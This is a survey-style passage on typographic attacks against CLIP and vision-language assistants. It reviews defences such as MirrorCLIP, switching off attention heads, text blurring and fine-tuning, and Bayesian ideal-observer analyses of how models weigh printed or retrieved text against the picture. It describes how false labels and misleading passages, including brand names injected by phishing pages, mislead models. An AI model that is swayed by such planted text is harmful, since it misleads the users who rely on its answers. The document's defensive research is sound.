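Objects usually remain recognisable in a mirror image, but most words become hard to read. *CLIP in Mirror* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used this difference to separate written words from visual content in an embedding without any training. On ten sets of clean photographs, the embeddings of a picture and its mirror image had an average cosine similarity of 0.985. With words pasted onto the pictures, the average fell to 0.823.

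Their method, MirrorCLIP, runs the encoder on the picture and on its mirror image, which gives two vectors x and x′. It marks every coordinate whose sign is the same in both. Let m be 1 for those coordinates and 0 for the others. Then

visual vector = x′ + m · x

textual vector = (1 − m) · x + m · (x − x′)

where the multiplication goes coordinate by coordinate. About 7% of the coordinates changed sign for clean photographs and 24% for photographs with words. A classifier then uses the visual vector to name the object, or the textual vector to identify the word.

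The table compares the average accuracy (%) of MirrorCLIP and the earlier methods, all with the same small network (ViT-B/32). The first four rows are Azuma and Matsui's results, and the last is from Wang, Yang and colleagues.

| Method | What it changes | Clean photographs (10 sets) | Pasted words (10 sets) | Real notes (3 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | nothing | 61.6 | 34.6 | 46.8 |
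| Projection | the output of both encoders | 49.5 | 37.4 | 63.6 |
| Averaged weights | the image encoder | 59.6 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Defense-Prefix | the text for each class | 60.9 | 44.2 | 64.5 |
| MirrorCLIP | the picture's embedding | 62.0 | 50.1 | 68.7 |

The averages for real notes give equal weight to three collections, although one has 1,000 photographs and the others fewer than 200 each. On the largest, RTA-100, plain CLIP scored about 47% and the methods were closer together than in the averages. Averaged weights reached 53.6%, the projection 57.6%, Defense-Prefix 58.0% and MirrorCLIP 64.9%. The projection's high average comes largely from the collection that Materzyńska and colleagues made themselves.

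A simpler test by Wang, Yang and colleagues suggests that MirrorCLIP's results are not strong evidence that text and objects are separable inside the embedding. When they gave CLIP only the mirror image and used its embedding unchanged, it scored 70.3% on real notes, slightly better than the full method. Most of the gain therefore comes from making the words illegible before the encoder processes them, which is closer to covering the text than to separating anything inside CLIP.

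MirrorCLIP's full formula protects better than the simple version against an attacker who writes backwards. When the researchers reversed all the attacked pictures, the full method scored 50.3%, while the simple version scored 37.6%, no better than plain CLIP on ordinary attacks. MirrorCLIP is also weaker against words that look much the same in a mirror, such as "mom" and "noon". On three sets of photographs, it gained about 5 points against such words, compared with 14 against other palindromes.

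The textual vector identified the written word on real notes 72.5% of the time, compared with 36.4% for the ordinary embedding, but it named the object in clean photographs only 3.5% of the time. The visual vector identified 5.3% of the words. Wang, Yang and colleagues nevertheless write that text and objects are too entangled for their method to separate them fully. Pictures they generated from one vector sometimes contained traces of the other.

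### Switching off the heads that read

The methods described so far work on the finished embedding, on the text beside it or on all the weights at once. *Dyslexify*, by Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, works at the point in the network where information about words enters the class token. They trained simple classifiers on the class token after every layer, one to name the object and one to name a word pasted on the picture. The object classifier improved gradually from layer to layer. The word classifier was poor in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network and was over 99% accurate by the last layer. Information about words thus reaches the class token later than much of the information about objects, and it arrives through attention heads.

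Their method needs no gradient-based training:

1. They paste words along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and rank every head by the share of the class token's attention that it directs to that strip.
2. They switch off the heads one at a time in that order, and keep a head off only if this raises accuracy on attacked photographs.
3. They stop when the next head would lower accuracy on clean photographs by a full point, or when ten heads in a row have brought no gain.

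Switching off a head stops it from writing to the class token but not to the patch tokens. The table shows results for five OpenCLIP networks, from smallest to largest. The attacked photographs come from ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet categories, and each has a false category name pasted on it. Word recognition means choosing the right word from a short list for each IIIT5K picture. Accuracies are percentages, given first before and then after the heads are switched off.

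| Network | Heads off | Attacked photographs | Clean photographs | Word recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

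Switching off between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads raised accuracy under attack by 17 to 22 points and lowered it by less than a point on clean photographs. Losses on the other clean sets were also below a point, except that ViT-L lost 1.7 points on aircraft models and 1.2 on food. On the real notes of RTA-100, accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points.

The changes that produced these gains also reduced word recognition, by 12 to 31 points with the short list and by 9 to 20 with a longer one. Hufe and colleagues conclude that the altered models are unsuitable for applications that benefit from reading. The result supports separability because it shows that the heads responsible for reading contribute little to recognising objects.

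The separation is incomplete, however. The altered ViT-H still recognised 51.3% of the words, so some information about text must reach the class token through other heads. All five altered models also still did 6 to 14 points worse on attacked photographs than on clean ones.

Hufe and colleagues also tested a much simpler defence on the same photographs. They ran a text detector on each picture and blurred whatever it found before giving the picture to an unaltered CLIP. This scored between 68.5% and 80.8% on the attacked photographs, beating their own method on every network, and changed clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Using both defences together was usually no better than blurring alone. Blurring requires running a detector on every picture, whereas the heads are chosen once and add no computation after that. Large printed words pasted on a photograph are also probably easier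 to detect than a small handwritten note. Still, a developer who can run the detector gets more protection from it and can turn it off when the words matter.

No method scores best on every collection of real notes, either. With ViT-L, switching off heads scored higher than Defense-Prefix on RTA-100 (71.0% against 62.2%) but lower on the notes collected by Materzyńska and colleagues (60.6% against 82.8%).

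### A test on melanoma

Hufe and colleagues also tried their method on classifying skin lesions, a task that never requires reading. They used WhyLesionCLIP, a ViT-L CLIP model for skin lesion photographs. They pasted false labels onto the photographs in four collections, then switched off attention heads by the same procedure, using skin photographs from ISIC2019 in place of ImageNet.

| Collection | Clean | Clean, heads off | False label | False label, heads off |
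|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8 | 77.5 | 55.2 | 70.9 |
| Melanoma | 84.1 | 84.4 | 62.1 | 81.4 |
| BCN20k | 32.0 | 32.5 | 19.7 | 26.5 |
| HAM10k | 35.7 | 40.2 | 19.5 | 24.4 |

False labels lowered accuracy by up to 22 points, and the defence recovered up to 19. In ISIC2019 the model chooses between benign and malignant, so 55.2% is little better than guessing. On the Melanoma collection, the altered model came within 3 points of its clean accuracy.

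The results on the other collections are less impressive. ISIC2019 supplied the photographs for choosing the heads, and it draws on the same hospital collections as BCN20k and HAM10k, so these three are not independent tests. The model chooses among eight diagnoses in BCN20k and seven in HAM10k, and it gets about a third right even without an attack, so few clinics would rely on it whether or not it could read printed words.

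Hufe and colleagues also found that the class token of WhyXrayCLIP, a related model for X-rays, held more information about pasted words. They suggest that the model learned this from its training images, since many X-rays carry a printed letter such as "R", which usually marks the patient's right side. An encoder that could not read this letter would lose information that radiologists use, so even in medicine, whether an encoder should read text depends on the kind of image.

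### Why assistants gain so little

All the gains above are for classifiers that use a single summary vector. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that assistants such as LLaVA also use the patch tokens, which still encode the text, and they leave open how their method affects these assistants.

In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the approach to assistants. They use a different test to look for reading heads in the last fifth of the layers. For each head, they draw many random directions in its output space and measure how strongly attention to each patch pushes the output along each direction. A head counts as a reading head if these pushes come mostly from patches with text. The search takes under a minute on 1,280 pictures.

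In classifiers, this raised average accuracy across five CLIP networks from about 58% to 77% on photographs with realistic false text. Switching off heads with the *Dyslexify* procedure, using the same small amount of data, gave 73%, and Defense-Prefix gave 70%. All three averaged 81% on clean photographs.

For assistants, Liu, Ye and colleagues set the output of the chosen heads to zero for every patch token. They tested seven assistants on RIO-Bench questions about pictures with misleading text. Qwen3-VL-4B improved from 62.95% to 63.92%. The two larger Qwen3-VL models gained 1.6 and 1.1 points, and the two Gemma 3 models gained 1.7 and 1.5. The two InternVL3.5 models hardly changed. On clean pictures, the same intervention changed accuracy by −0.3 to +0.6 points, so the smaller gains are not much larger than its side effects.

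Part of the reason is probably that a patch token covering a letter gets the letter's strokes directly from the pixels, so switching off a few heads in the last fifth of the layers does not remove them. The assistant's language model can also give the words too much weight after reading them correctly, and no change to the encoder's late layers would correct that. The encoders of these assistants often have no class token, so Liu, Ye and colleagues had to use the first patch token instead when they searched for reading heads, and they may have missed some.

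Removing information about written words more thoroughly from the patch tokens might protect an assistant better, but the assistant needs those same tokens to answer questions about both the fruit and the note.

### What "separable" means here

Developers can suppress CLIP's ability to read without losing much else. This ability occupies a small part of the embedding and reaches the class token mainly through a small share of the attention heads. But developers can't remove it completely without harming other abilities. The projection removed nearly all of the reading but harmed object recognition, while switching off heads spared object recognition but left a good part of the reading.

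Averaging weights, applying a projection or removing heads also suppresses text in the same way for every picture, whether it shows a lesion or a bus timetable. Defense-Prefix and MirrorCLIP are more flexible. For a particular search, the user can leave out Defense-Prefix's invented word or choose MirrorCLIP's textual vector. But the user, or some other program, has to know beforehand whether the words matter.

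The network contains a signal that text is present. In ViT-B, the head most strongly tied to text attends more to the picture when it contains writing, and this alone distinguished attacked from clean photographs with a score of 0.887, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signal also rose for watermarks and copyright notices in ordinary photographs, so it can indicate that a picture contains words, but not whether they are false or whether anyone has asked about them.

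A developer could train one general encoder on pictures with text and derive a weaker reader from it for tasks that never involve words, instead of training a second encoder from scratch. Choosing the heads took about an hour for ViT-B and under seven hours for ViT-H on a single graphics processor, and Hufe and colleagues found that a small part of the data gives nearly the same choice. The derived model would probably be less robust than one that never learned to read. Cao and colleagues' model, trained without any text pictures, lost only 2 points to pasted words, but the attack and the network were different, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

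## How much weight printed text deserves as evidence

Defences such as switching off attention heads reduce the influence of every printed word, true or false. Whether this improves a model depends on how much influence the words should have had. Research on human perception offers a standard called the ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows how reliable each source of evidence is and combines them by the rules of probability.

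Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, trace how this standard arose. Psychologists at first thought that when the senses conflict, one dominates, as when a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet. Later experiments showed that making one sense less reliable, for example by blurring what people saw, could let the other take over. Ideal-observer models explained this as a gradual shift, with each sense weighted by its reliability.

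### Adding up the evidence

Suppose that an object must be either an apple or an iPad, and that the observer has a picture of it and a label stuck to it. If the two clues are independent, the ideal observer computes

log [P(apple | picture, label) / P(iPad | picture, label)] =
log [P(apple) / P(iPad)] + log [P(picture | apple) / P(picture | iPad)] + log [P(label | apple) / P(label | iPad)]

The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, which reflects how common apples and iPads are. The other two are log-likelihood ratios. One compares how often such a picture occurs with apples and with iPads, and the other does the same for the label. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios.

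In an invented example, apples and iPads are equally common, the picture favours "apple" by 20 to 1, and the label favours "iPad" by 5 to 1. The picture contributes +3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20) and the label −1.6. The sum is 1.4, so "apple" wins by 4 to 1. If a model counts the label's log-evidence three times, the label contributes −4.8, and "iPad" wins by about 6 to 1. This model has seen the apple clearly and read the label correctly, and its only error is giving the label too much weight when combining the two.

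Ignoring the label would give the right answer here, but with too much confidence. If the picture were blurred and favoured "apple" by only 2 to 1, ignoring the label would give the wrong answer, because the label should shift the odds to 2.5 to 1 in favour of "iPad".

### Who writes the labels

The label's likelihood ratio depends on how people use labels. If 90% of iPads and 1% of apples carry the label "iPad", the ratio is 90 to 1 in favour of "iPad". If someone then puts "iPad" labels on a further 10% of apples, 11% of apples carry one, and the ratio falls to 0.90/0.11, or about 8 to 1. The table combines the label with the same picture, which favours "apple" by 20 to 1.

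| Apples labelled "iPad" | What the label is worth | Correct conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 to 1 for "iPad" | "iPad" by 4.5 to 1 |
| 4.5% | 20 to 1 for "iPad" | even |
| 11% | 8 to 1 for "iPad" | "apple" by 2.4 to 1 |
| 90% | nothing | "apple" by 20 to 1 |

The picture and the label look the same in every row, so the observer can find the right weight only by knowing something about the place, such as whether strangers can stick things on the shelves. A pharmacist can reasonably trust a printed label over the look of a white tablet, but a moderator checking uploads from people who want to evade a filter should trust the text much less.

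This also affects how to read a benchmark such as SCAM, in which every note is false. An observer who knew this would treat each written word as evidence that the object is something else, and would do very well on SCAM but very badly in a supermarket, where most labels are true. An encoder trained on web pictures has the opposite problem, because most labels it learned from were true and an attacker can raise the share of false ones after training.

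### When the clues are not independent

The sum is valid only if the picture gives no further information about the label once the object is known. This condition fails when the picture and the label have a common source. A counterfeiter who copies a handbag's shape usually copies its logo too, so the two together are weaker evidence of a genuine bag than the sum suggests. Similarly, if someone packs the wrong item in a box printed with a toaster's picture and name, that one mistake makes both misleading.

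Repeated labels are an extreme case. If one "iPod" label counts as 5 to 1 evidence, multiplying the ratios for eight copies gives about 390,000 to 1, but eight copies pasted by the same person are little more evidence than one. The clues can also be physically linked, since a large note hides part of the apple and a shaky camera blurs both the fruit and the writing.

### Following text that contradicts the picture

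*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested how ten assistants respond when a written passage disagrees with a picture. It used 5,500 questions about everyday photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and screenshots of websites. Each question came with a passage that supported the correct answer, supported a wrong answer, or was unrelated. The instructions warned the assistants that the text might contain errors.

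They asked each question with the picture alone, with the passage alone and with both. Where the picture and the passage led to different answers, they counted how often the model gave each one when it had both. The text preference ratio is the share of those answers that matched the passage, excluding answers that matched neither. The table gives percentages for passages that supported a wrong answer. VQAv2 contains everyday photographs and MathVista mathematical questions.

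| Model | VQAv2, picture only | VQAv2, false passage | Text preference | MathVista, picture only | MathVista, false passage | Text preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 | 56.3 | 49.3 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 | 58.9 | 41.2 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 55.4 | 28.9 | 70.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 | 42.9 | 67.6 | 34.0 | 21.7 | 67.6 |
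| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 | 35.8 | 19.7 | 84.2 |

Deng and colleagues call this pattern "blind faith in text". The description suits LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which in conflicts on VQAv2 followed false passages almost as often as true ones (85.5% against 86.3%). Half of the relevant passages in this test were true, and the model answered 79.5% of the VQAv2 questions correctly from the picture alone. When the two sources disagreed, its answer from the picture was therefore right nearly four times as often as the passage. Given these rates, the model would usually have done better to follow the picture.

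The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion on MathVista. LLaVA-NeXT-7B was right only 35.8% of the time from the picture, so when its answer conflicted with the passage, the passage was nearly twice as likely to be right. A strong preference for text was therefore reasonable. The preference ratio measures which source the model follows, but it cannot show whether the model was right to follow it.

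Deng and colleagues also found signs that the models do weigh the sources to some degree. Models tended to follow the text when they were confident in their text-only answer and unsure of their picture-only answer, and to follow the picture in the opposite case. But telling the models which source to rely on had little effect. Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference was 16.8% when it was told to "focus on the text" and 14.2% when it was told to "focus on the image". Phi-3.5, a smaller model, followed the text more when the passage came before the picture instead of after it, although the evidence was the same.

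An attacker who controls the text can mislead some models. In the website screenshot test, models had to name a site's brand from a screenshot and the page's code, where phishing sites can insert a false brand name. This attack cut Molmo-7B's accuracy from 87.4% to 41.4% but did not reduce that of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet.

### Strong evidence or a heavy weight

A model may follow a passage because the passage is strong evidence or because the model gives text too much weight. To separate these explanations, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman used 2,765 questions, many from Deng and colleagues' collection, each with a picture and a passage that contradicted it. They made 36 versions of every question by combining six levels of blur in the picture with six levels of random word replacement in the passage.

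For each version, they measured how strongly a model favoured the passage's answer over the picture's. The score is a difference between two log-probabilities, each averaged over the tokens (word pieces) of the answer so that longer answers are not at a disadvantage. They took this score four times, with the question alone, with the passage, with the picture and with both. The score for the question alone serves as the prior π₀. Subtracting it from the score with one source gives that source's evidence, e_T for the text and e_V for the picture. They then predicted the score with both sources as

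s = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + π₀

The weights β_T and β_V are the same for every question in a dataset, but the evidence varies with the question and the degree of damage. An ideal observer would have β_T = β_V = 1.

They fitted the weights on versions in which at most one source was damaged, then tested the formula on new questions with both sources damaged. R², the share of the variation in the scores that a formula explains, was between 0.80 and 0.86 for three of the four models and 0.69 for Gemma3-4B. With both weights fixed at 1, it was only 0.48 to 0.72. A rule that follows the more confident source did worse still, at 0.45 to 0.61, so the models appear to blend the sources rather than rely on one.

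| Model | R² | Text weight ÷ picture weight | Text evidence ÷ picture evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.85 | 1.06–1.45 | 1.4–2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.80 | 0.56–0.68 | 1.4–2.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.69 | 0.96–1.27 | 1.4–3.8 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.86 | 0.56–0.65 | 1.9–3.1 |

The ranges cover the three datasets, and the evidence ratios are for undamaged inputs. For every model, the passage was stronger evidence than the picture, as expected, because the passage states its answer while the model has to work out an answer from the picture. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash still gave the picture more weight.

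A model can give pictures more weight than text and still follow the text. On RealworldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B's weights were 0.48 for text and 0.71 for pictures. Its average text evidence was 4.77, its average picture evidence was −1.65, and its prior was −0.10. The predicted score is 0.48 × 4.77 − 0.71 × 1.65 − 0.10, or about 1.0, and a positive score means that the model should follow the text. Reducing its weight on text further would make it less accurate whenever the passage was right.

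Barua and colleagues tested whether the weights are stable by damaging the inputs in other ways, blacking out parts of the pictures and rewriting the passages to support their answers less and less clearly. The old weights predicted the new scores almost as well as weights fitted to those scores, with R² differing by at most 0.021 for every model. Allowing the effect of one source to depend on the other improved R² by at most 0.001. The models thus treat text and picture as independent clues. The clues may not be independent in the world, so the counterfeit handbag could still mislead the models.

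The scores in their test only approximate true log-odds. When the models could reason before choosing an answer, their choices agreed with the sign of the score in 75% to 82% of the cases where they chose consistently. Random error in the measured evidence also tends to pull fitted weights below 1, so the ratios between the weights are more informative than their absolute sizes.

### A comparison with the ideal observer

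Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, correct for this kind of error and compare models directly with the ideal observer. Their text consists of documents like those a search system might retrieve for an assistant. They asked four open models 2,000 questions about objects, colours and positions in photographs. In the conflict test, a document gave a plausible wrong answer, such as a similar animal, and the model had to choose between the picture's answer and the document's. They asked each question with the options in both orders and measured the evidence from each source separately, using a blank grey picture when they tested the document alone.

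They also paired the questions to test whether a model was following the text. One picture might show a cat with a document that mentions a dog, while its partner shows a dog with a document that mentions a cat. A model that answers "dog" both times is following neither source consistently and may be biased towards that answer.

| Model | Picture weight | Text weight | Odds of choosing the document's answer | Text both times | Picture both times | Same answer both times |
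|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 18% | 47% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 3.72 | 41% | 19% | 41% |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 2.71 | 56% | 16% | 28% |

The two LLaVA models gave text more weight than pictures, InternVL3 did the opposite, and Qwen2-VL was nearly balanced. All the weights were below 1, so each source counted for less in combination than it did alone. For about a third of the pairs, the models preferred one answer whichever source supported it, and a simple conflict test would have counted half of those answers as following the text. The ideal observer's sum, with both weights at 1, explained only 35% to 56% of the variation in the combined scores.

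False documents can also mislead newer models. In a smaller run on 500 questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 96.8% correctly when the document was true. When the document was false, it answered 60.2% correctly and gave the document's false answer to 33.8% of the questions. Basavaraj and Chandel could not estimate the model's weights because they had no access to its probabilities, and they did not test people for comparison.

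A weight of 1 is ideal only if the model's own reading of each source is accurate. If a model takes a label on its own as evidence of 90 to 1, but false labels have become common enough to make it worth only 8 to 1, a weight of 1 repeats the mistake. A weight of one half would turn 90 to 1 into about 9.5 to 1 (the square root of 90), which is nearly right. A low weight on text, such as InternVL3's, could therefore be a sensible allowance for unreliable text. Neither experiment can show whether it is that or a bias, because neither measures how often such text is true where people use the model.

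Basavaraj and Chandel also tested a simple rule for cases where adding the documents changed the answer, which was to keep the answer based on the picture alone. With a single false document, this raised accuracy by 19 to 44 percentage points. With a true document and a heavily blurred picture, it lowered accuracy by 47 to 53 points, from 95% or more. Whether the rule helped therefore depended on which source was unreliable.

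In such conflicts, the model may sometimes find the right part of the picture and still answer wrongly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared attention inside assistants with the regions that people had marked as containing the answer. The later layers attended to those regions even when the assistant answered wrongly. Attention to a region does not prove that the model extracted the right information from it, but the result fits a failure to combine evidence better than a failure to find the right region.

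### Colour words and the Stroop task

In all of these conflict experiments, the model received the text as typed characters beside the picture, so it had every letter exactly, and the experimenters could change the passage without altering the picture. A word on a sticky note reaches the language model only through the image encoder. It may be only a few patches wide, and those patches may also contain part of the object. A passage supplied with a question may also deserve more trust than a note in the scene. The weights fitted for typed text therefore cannot be used for printed words.

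In the Stroop task, a well-known psychology test from 1935, people see a colour word in coloured ink and name the colour of the ink. When the word "red" appears in green ink, they respond more slowly and make more naming errors (*How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times*, 2025). *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) defines this effect, called the congruency effect, as the loss of performance when the two signals disagree, compared with when they agree.

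Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, gave the task to CLIP and SigLIP 2. They rendered ten colour words in each of ten inks, producing 10 matched pictures and 90 mismatched ones. The encoders identified the word by choosing among ten sentences such as "The text says red", and the ink by choosing among ten that named an ink colour. On the mismatched pictures, CLIP identified the word 97.8% of the time and the ink about 20% of the time. SigLIP 2 identified every word but only 5% to 6% of the inks, below the 10% expected from guessing.

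Changing the size, boldness or contrast of the letters made little difference as long as the word was legible. When Teker and colleagues scrambled the letters into a nonsense word, CLIP named the ink colour in about 78% of the pictures. CLIP can therefore detect the colour, but a readable colour word usually overrides it. The sentences about ink may make this more likely, because each contains a colour word that can match the printed one by spelling.

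Assistants had a similar problem, although the wording of the question mattered a lot. Asked "What color is the word in this image?", which could mean the ink colour or the colour the word names, LLaVA named only the ink colour in 54.4% of the mismatched pictures and InstructBLIP in 28.9%. Qwen2-VL-7B reached 60.0% when asked plainly for the ink colour, but only 31.1% when given a longer instruction to ignore the written word. Across nine other wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%.

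The label on the apple is evidence about the question being asked, but the word in a Stroop task is not evidence about the colour of its ink. The text should therefore get no weight in the Stroop task, and any influence it has is an error. The irrelevant word affects people too, mostly by slowing them down and causing some extra errors, whereas CLIP gave the wrong ink colour for four pictures in five.

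### Words printed over pictures

*Language-biased image classification* (Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues, 2022) uses a test closer to the labelled apple. In the human version, people name what a picture shows while trying to ignore a word printed on it. A wrong word slows them, and more so when its meaning is close to that of the pictured object.

One study printed each of 150 words in the centre of each of 274 pictures (41,100 combinations) and counted how often the word changed CLIP's answer. When the word was one of the possible answers, it changed the answer for 93% of the pictures with broad categories such as "animal" and for 74% with specific ones such as "dog". When the printed word was not a possible answer, specific words still changed 28% of the answers about broad categories, and broad words changed 41% of the answers about specific ones. Any change counted, so these rates may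 include cases in which the lettering only disturbed the picture.

Printed words changed CLIP's answer more often when it had been unsure about the picture alone. An ideal observer would do the same, since weaker visual evidence is easier to outweigh. But unlike in people, the effect did not depend on whether the word and the picture were related in meaning. For an ideal observer it should, because a picture of a wolf is weaker evidence against "dog" than against "taxi".

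Wang, Zhao and Larson did find that words misled CLIP more often when CLIP already rated them as similar to the picture. The results may differ because Lemesle and colleagues used a separate language model to compare the printed word with the name of CLIP's original answer, which misses any resemblance between the word and the particular photograph.

Describing the printed word in the candidate sentences helped, as it did in the tests by Cheng and colleagues. When every candidate sentence mentioned both the printed word and a possible object, the rate for specific categories fell from 74% to 35%. CLIP could then account for the word without using it to name the object.

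### The ideal-observer test with printed words

These tests show how often printed words win, but not whether a word wins because it is strong evidence or because the encoder gives it too much weight. To find out, researchers could adapt the method of Barua and colleagues, using four versions of each picture:

1. a plain background with a blank note, for the prior
2. the object with a blank note, for the visual evidence
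3. a plain background with the word on the note, for the evidence from the text
4. the object with the word on the note

SCAM already contains the second and fourth versions. The other two are easy to make, although a photograph without an object is unlike most training pictures. Researchers would then blur the object and the writing separately. They would need both true and false labels, so that a model could not score well just by ignoring text. Pairs that swap the object and the word would show whether a model merely prefers certain answers.

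Assistants would be scored by the probability they give each answer. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this in a Stroop test of 13 open models. It uses the log-probability of the correct ink colour, which gives a graded result in place of the delay people would show.

In CLIP, the log-odds between two labels are the difference between their cosine similarities to the image, divided by the temperature τ. In the invented example of the apple with the "iPad" note, the log-odds for "apple" fell from 8 to −2, so the note counted as evidence of e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, for "iPad". Even if every iPad carried such a note, that weight would be correct only if at most about one apple in 22,000 did.

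The formula may fit CLIP less well than it fits assistants. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so a word that moves the embedding towards "iPad" also weakens the visual evidence for the apple. If that effect is large, the score will depend on how the printed and visual clues interact, and a single weight for printed text will not describe the encoder.

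## Whether the encoder or the language model should decide when to read

How much weight a printed word deserves depends on the question as well as on how often labels are true. If a picture shows a piece of fruit on a table with a note that says "iPad", a model asked what is on the table should give the note little weight, while a model asked what the note says should ignore the fruit. In most systems the image encoder does not receive the question, and only the language model, if there is one, gets both the question and the image tokens. Some researchers would therefore let the language model decide when to read, while others would pass the question to the encoder.

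### Why one fixed weight cannot suit every question

Suppose that an encoder's embedding of a labelled object is

z = v + λw

where v stands for the visual content, w for the written word, and λ for how strongly the encoder mixes the word in. A label with text embedding t then scores v·t + λ(w·t). Scaling z to length 1 divides every label's score by the same number, so it does not change which label wins.

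In the invented coordinates used earlier for fruit, gadgets and the letters of "iPad", let v be (1, 0, 0) and w be (0, 0, 1), with the text "apple" at (1, 0, 0) and the text "iPad" at (0, 0.6, 0.8). "Apple" scores 1 and "iPad" scores 0.8λ. The encoder answers "What object is this?" correctly only when λ is below 1.25 and "What does it say?" correctly only when λ is above 1.25, so no single value of λ works for both questions.

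The argument assumes that both questions use the same two label embeddings, so it fails if the user can write labels that respond to only one part of z. If the label for the object iPad is at (0, 1, 0), the scores for the object question are 1 and 0 whatever λ is. Labels that differ only in the letter coordinates would answer the reading question for any λ above zero. Real CLIP models allow this only in part. Defense-Prefix, which changes only the label text, recovers some of the accuracy lost to real notes. But the sentences about ink colour that Teker and colleagues used mostly failed to direct CLIP to the ink when the word named another colour.

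Even with ideal labels, λ matters to any system that uses a similarity cut-off. In the example, the picture's cosine with "apple" is 1/√(1 + λ²), which is 0.71 when λ is 1 and 0.45 when λ is 2. A robot that accepts an object only above the cut-off could miss a labelled apple even though "apple" ranked first.

The argument also weakens when the encoder passes on many patch tokens. Each token has its own mixture, zᵢ = vᵢ + λwᵢ, and wᵢ is close to zero wherever there is no writing. In simplified form, a language model that attends to the tokens computes

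Σᵢ aᵢ(q) zᵢ

where the attention weights aᵢ(q) depend on the question q. If tokens covering the note get 2% of the attention for the object question and 80% for the reading question, the word's effective weight is 0.02λ in one case and 0.8λ in the other, with the same encoder. Real tokens are less tidy, because the encoder's own attention can carry information about the note into tokens that cover the fruit.

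*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives direct evidence that the question changes how an assistant represents a picture. In its experiment, a task description came before the picture, and simple classifiers were trained on the tokens covering each object to predict whether the task referred to that object. The classifiers were at chance in the early layers and most accurate in the middle to late layers. With no task description, or with one that merely listed the objects, they stayed at chance in every layer. The experiment tested objects, not printed words, but it shows that a language model can rework the encoder's output to suit the task.

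The fixed-weight argument therefore applies to systems that store one vector per picture and compare it with ordinary labels. For assistants, it supports the weaker conclusion that λ must be large enough for the language model to read the words.

### The same photograph with two kinds of question

Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, tested whether assistants change their use of text when only the question changes. Their benchmark, RIO-Bench, starts from the photographs in TextVQA, which come with questions about the writing in them. The photographs originally belong to Open Images, a collection with object labels, so the researchers could add a question about an object to each one. Each of the 3,166 test photographs appears in four situations:

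- a question about an object, with the original photograph
- the same question, with the name of an absent object printed on the photograph
- a question about the writing, with the original photograph
- the same question, with a false answer printed on the photograph

In the object question, the assistant picks which of four objects is present. The three wrong options range from a close relative of the right answer to a distant one in Open Images' category tree. The printed word always names one of these three, and the attack is hardest to resist when it names the closest relative. In an open-ended version, the assistant names the objects without being given any options.

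For the text questions, the language model Llama 3 wrote wrong answers of the right type, such as "11:00" for a clock showing 1:30. A program printed these away from the words that give the correct answer. Waseda and colleagues excluded the nearest positions because people might not have known which text the question meant. The added words never cover existing text.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 96.9% of the object questions correctly on the original photographs, 65.9% on the attacked ones, and 58.0% with the hardest attacks. All six assistants tested lost 20 to 41 points on the object questions but only 4 to 9 on the text questions. False labels therefore did the most harm when the assistant should have ignored text altogether.

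### Training an assistant to ignore text, or to choose

Waseda and colleagues compared three ways of improving the assistants. The first needs no training and uses the describe-first prompts of Cheng and colleagues.

The other two train the assistant further on 16,000 examples. In one, every example is an object question with a false label, so the assistant can learn to ignore text. In the other, half the examples are of that kind and half are text questions with a false answer printed on the picture. Both use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The table gives accuracies in percent, with the attacked columns averaged over difficulty levels.

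| Assistant and remedy | Object, original | Object, attacked | Text, original | Text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, unchanged | 93.5 | 73.7 | 49.5 | 45.1 |
| Describe first | 86.1 | 71.4 | 46.1 | 42.1 |
| Trained to ignore text | 97.6 | 98.1 | 30.3 | 22.6 |
| Trained on both kinds | 97.4 | 97.9 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unchanged | 96.9 | 65.9 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
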